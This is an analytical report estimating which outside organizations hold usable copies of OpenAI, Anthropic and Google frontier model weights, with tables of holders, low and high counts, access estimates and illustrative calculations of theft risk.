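It is more useful to count organizations than replicas, because the number of replicas mostly reflects how busy a service is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the clouds' managed services used about 10% of the computing for Claude in 2025. For OpenAI, Microsoft's services used at most about a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. Each partner still had whole models, so a thief could get a complete model by stealing a single replica from any of them.

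An organization counts as a holder only if it could run the model without the developer. This excludes shareholders, licensees that have never received the files, and landlords that have only encrypted drives. It also excludes a bank with an AWS AI Factory, where Amazon is the holder because its staff run the machines. The counts leave out the developer's own copy.

Released and unreleased models should be counted separately, because a cloud company must have the weights of a model it runs for its customers but doesn't need the weights of a model the developer keeps to itself. A model sold only to selected customers, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, counts as released.

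A usable copy is "documented" if a company or court has described the holder's access directly, and "inferred" if that access follows from other evidence. It is "unknown" if the weights are probably on the host's machines but nobody has disclosed whether the host could run them on its own. The low count includes the documented and inferred cases, and the high count adds the unknown ones.

### The holders compared

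Most of the holders are the cloud partners and landlords already described, but Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, may also have a copy of an OpenAI model. *The classified frontier* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 there in May 2025, in locked briefcases under armed guard. The laboratory wanted to run o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on a supercomputer with no outside connection. If the account is right, Los Alamos can run o3 without OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can't switch it off remotely.

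CoreWeave appears in the table for both developers because Epoch AI lists it as a supplier to OpenAI and, from 2026, to Anthropic.

| Holder and model | Legal right | Physical custody | Operational access | Expiry | Evidence of a usable copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: OpenAI models | License to use and build on them | Yes | Yes | Through 2032 | Documented |
| Amazon: OpenAI models | To serve customers, with some adaptation | Yes | Yes | Not public | Inferred |
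| Google: OpenAI models | To sell them in a private preview | Yes | Not public | Not public | Unknown |
| Oracle: OpenAI models | None known | Yes | OpenAI runs the models; Oracle's access is not public | Not public | Unknown |
| CoreWeave: OpenAI models and Claude | None known | Likely | The developers run the models; CoreWeave's access is not public | Not public | Unknown |
| Los Alamos: OpenAI's o3 | To use it, presumably | Yes | Yes | Not public | Inferred, from one unsigned account |
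| Amazon: Claude | To serve customers | Yes | Yes | Not public | Documented |
| Google: Claude | To serve customers | Yes | Yes | Not public | Documented |
| Microsoft: Claude | To sell it | Yes, for seven models | Anthropic runs the models; control of the keys is not public | Not public | Unknown |
| SpaceX: Claude | None known | Almost certainly | Anthropic runs the models; SpaceX's access is not public | 90 days after notice, which is possible from January 2027 | Unknown |
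| US defense systems: older Claude models | To use them | Yes | Yes, through suppliers | Up to six months from March 2026 | Documented in court, but may have ended |
| Apple: Gemini | Reportedly to use and distill it | Yes, for at least some models | Yes | Not public | Inferred, from press reports |
| Disconnected customer sites: Gemini | To use it on site | Yes | Google or an approved contractor | Not public | Unknown |

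Amazon's copy of Claude counts as documented because Anthropic's *Claude on AWS* describes the models on Bedrock as "fully managed by AWS". Amazon's copy of OpenAI's models is inferred from AWS's general rules for Bedrock, because neither Amazon nor OpenAI has said outright that AWS alone runs them.

### Low and high counts

| Models | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, released | 2: Microsoft and Amazon | 5: also Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
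| OpenAI, unreleased | 0 | 5: the same companies |
| Anthropic, released | 2: Amazon and Google | 5: also Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic, unreleased | 0 | 5: the same companies |

These counts cover only each developer's leading models. Including older models would add Los Alamos for OpenAI and perhaps the defense systems for Anthropic. Including small models would add Cerebras, which runs one of OpenAI's coding models. For Claude Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's high count falls to four, because there is no evidence that their weights are on Azure.

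Amazon is the only company in both low counts, so it is the only outsider that can very probably run both developers' best released models. It has been in both counts only since 2026, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. On December 1, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, so Amazon is unlikely to stop running them soon.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave appear in both high counts, so there are six organizations in all rather than ten. Someone who broke into one of those four might find the weights of two rival developers.

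The low count for unreleased models is zero because there is no public evidence that any partner can currently run one. Microsoft may have a right to OpenAI's internal models, but Glenn K. Lockwood, who summarized the October 2025 terms, also found it unclear what counts as research IP. This count excludes models about to launch, which a cloud company may already have for testing.

The high count for unreleased models is much more speculative. Oracle's machines have been used for training at Abilene, and Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips and probably on Google's. AWS's AI chief, Matt Wood, said in September, "We partnered with OpenAI on model training" (Haranas 2026, *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*). He may have meant that OpenAI trains its models on AWS, or only that the companies work together on customized ones. For some of the other hosts, there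 is no direct evidence of unreleased models, but nothing rules them out.

### Why the range is so wide

Each high count includes three extra companies that have, or probably have, the developer's weights on their machines. The developer is known to run the software in every case except Google's preview of OpenAI's models. Whether the host could run the model alone depends on who controls the encryption keys and how well the servers resist tampering, and the companies have published neither.

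The number of usable copies is probably closer to two than to five, if we exclude cloud providers that could steal a copy but haven't. A developer that runs its own software has no reason to give its cloud provider the keys to the weights, and extracting weights from a running server takes skill and planning.

The high count better reflects the risk of theft, because an intruder or a dishonest technician can attack any site where the weights are in use. Jain and colleagues write that most inference still runs without confidential computing. A sealed hardware module that kept the weights from the machine's owner would bring the two counts closer together. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing such a module eighth in importance among AI security priorities.

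New contracts will raise the high count. TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). It would become the sixth possible holder of OpenAI's models once OpenAI loaded a leading model there. AWS AI Factories could put Claude in a hundred more buildings without changing the count, because Amazon would be the only holder of those copies. A count of organizations therefore understates the risk from physical break-ins.

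### Why Google has fewer outside hosts

Google trains and serves Gemini largely on its own machines. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, was using computing power equal to about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 accelerators, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. Cloud partners own virtually all of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, while DeepMind uses its parent company's. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used roughly half of Google's AI computing power, though the share could have been anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

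Google could therefore keep Gemini entirely to itself and still have a large business, but it has chosen to share the model in at least two ways. Google's low count is one, because Apple reportedly has complete access to Gemini in its own data centers. The high count can't be worked out, because Google hasn't published how many disconnected sites run Gemini or whether they could keep running it without license renewals from Google.

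OpenAI and Anthropic can't make the same choice. They could stop the clouds from operating their models, as Anthropic has done with Microsoft, but they would still need other companies' machines. If either developer ended every managed model service, its low count might fall to zero while most of its hosts remained. OpenAI would also have to persuade Microsoft to give up its license.

### Estimates of how many people have access

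The published estimates are for the number of people with access, not the number of organizations, and they differ by a factor of more than ten. They come mainly from the dispute over Anthropic's security commitments. Habryka said that 2,000 to 3,000 people had access to the relevant machines and that readers of the policy expected 50 to 100.

Karnofsky's narrower definition, authorized access to the weights themselves, gives a much lower number. He wrote that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet this definition. If 50 to 100 Anthropic staff met it, the total would be under 200.

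Habryka later also guessed that hundreds of people have both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. He added that there might be only tens, because he didn't know whom Anthropic had authorized at the cloud companies.

Another participant argued that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to its data. He cited a review of AWS's Nitro System by the security firm NCC Group, which found no gaps that would compromise AWS's security claims. AWS's promise has had at least one outside review, then, although Cornelißen found none when he examined the offer to run Claude on customers' premises. Habryka answered that data center hardware has a long history of flaws that someone with unlimited physical access can exploit.

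Both estimates can be right because they count different kinds of access. The number of people with authorized access is the better measure of how many accounts a hacker could usefully take over, and some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted that number kept in the low tens. The number with access to the machines matters more if a host's managers order a theft, because they could send whichever employees they needed. None of these figures comes from a staff list or an audit, and they cover only Anthropic. OpenAI's could be quite different.

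### How the number of holders affects the risk

Suppose, as an illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance of losing the weights to a thief in any year, and that the holders' risks are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* holders loses them in a year is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 4.0% for two holders and 11.4% for six. On the high count, a thief could take a leading OpenAI model from six places, including OpenAI itself.

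The 2% is invented, but it is close to the only relevant published guess. Habryka guessed a 6% chance of an attempt by Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which is about 2% for each company if they are equally likely to make one. His guess excludes attacks by outsiders and includes attempts that would fail.

The next table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Two holders | Six holders |
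|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 2% risk | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Each has a 2% risk, half of it from a flaw they all share | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| One has a 10% risk and the others 2% | 11.8% | 18.6% |
| One has a 10% risk and the others 1% | 10.9% | 14.4% |

In the second row, thieves have a 1% chance each year of finding a flaw in something every holder uses, such as a chip's firmware. Each holder also has a separate 1% risk. The chance of at least one theft is lower than with independent risks because some of the thefts would happen together. But the developer can't reduce the shared 1% by dropping hosts, and such a flaw could expose several developers' models at once.

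A flaw in one chipmaker's products would be more likely to affect all of OpenAI's hosts than all of Anthropic's. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, and Jain and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 92%. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's computing by power at the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs made up the rest.

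One weak holder can matter more than the number of holders. Two holders with risks of 10% and 2% are slightly more dangerous than six with 2% each. If one of six holders has a 10% risk and the other five have 2% each, halving the risk at the five stronger sites reduces the total from 18.6% to 14.4%, while bringing the weak site down to 2% reduces it to 11.4%. A developer should therefore start by securing its weakest host, which is more likely to be a small, fast-growing provider than Amazon or Google. Such a provider would appear only in the high count.

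### Withdrawal, competition and the right to modify

Holders with equally good security can still pose very different risks to the developer, depending mainly on whether the developer can withdraw the model, whether the holder competes with the developer, and whether the holder is allowed to change the model.

Anthropic's engineers can delete Claude from SpaceX's servers themselves, as long as they still have a connection. On Bedrock, the developer has to ask AWS to do it. Nothing in the published terms lets OpenAI withdraw its released models from Microsoft before the end of 2032. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists controls, such as rate limits, that are lost once someone downloads the weights. Many of them still exist when a cloud company runs the model, but the cloud company operates them, so they protect the developer only while the two companies cooperate.

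Every company in the low counts competes with the developer whose models it can run. These companies have the most to gain from studying a rival's weights, and they have the engineers to do it. Among the possible holders in the high counts, SpaceX competes directly through Grok, while Oracle and CoreWeave mainly rent out machines. A copy at Oracle may be easier for an outsider to steal, but Oracle would gain less from studying it.

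Microsoft has the broadest known right to change another developer's frontier model. Amazon may adapt OpenAI's models for some of its own products. Neither Amazon nor Google is known to be allowed to modify Claude for its own purposes. If OpenAI gave Amazon a license like Microsoft's, the number of holders would stay at two, but both companies could then lawfully build new models from OpenAI's weights.
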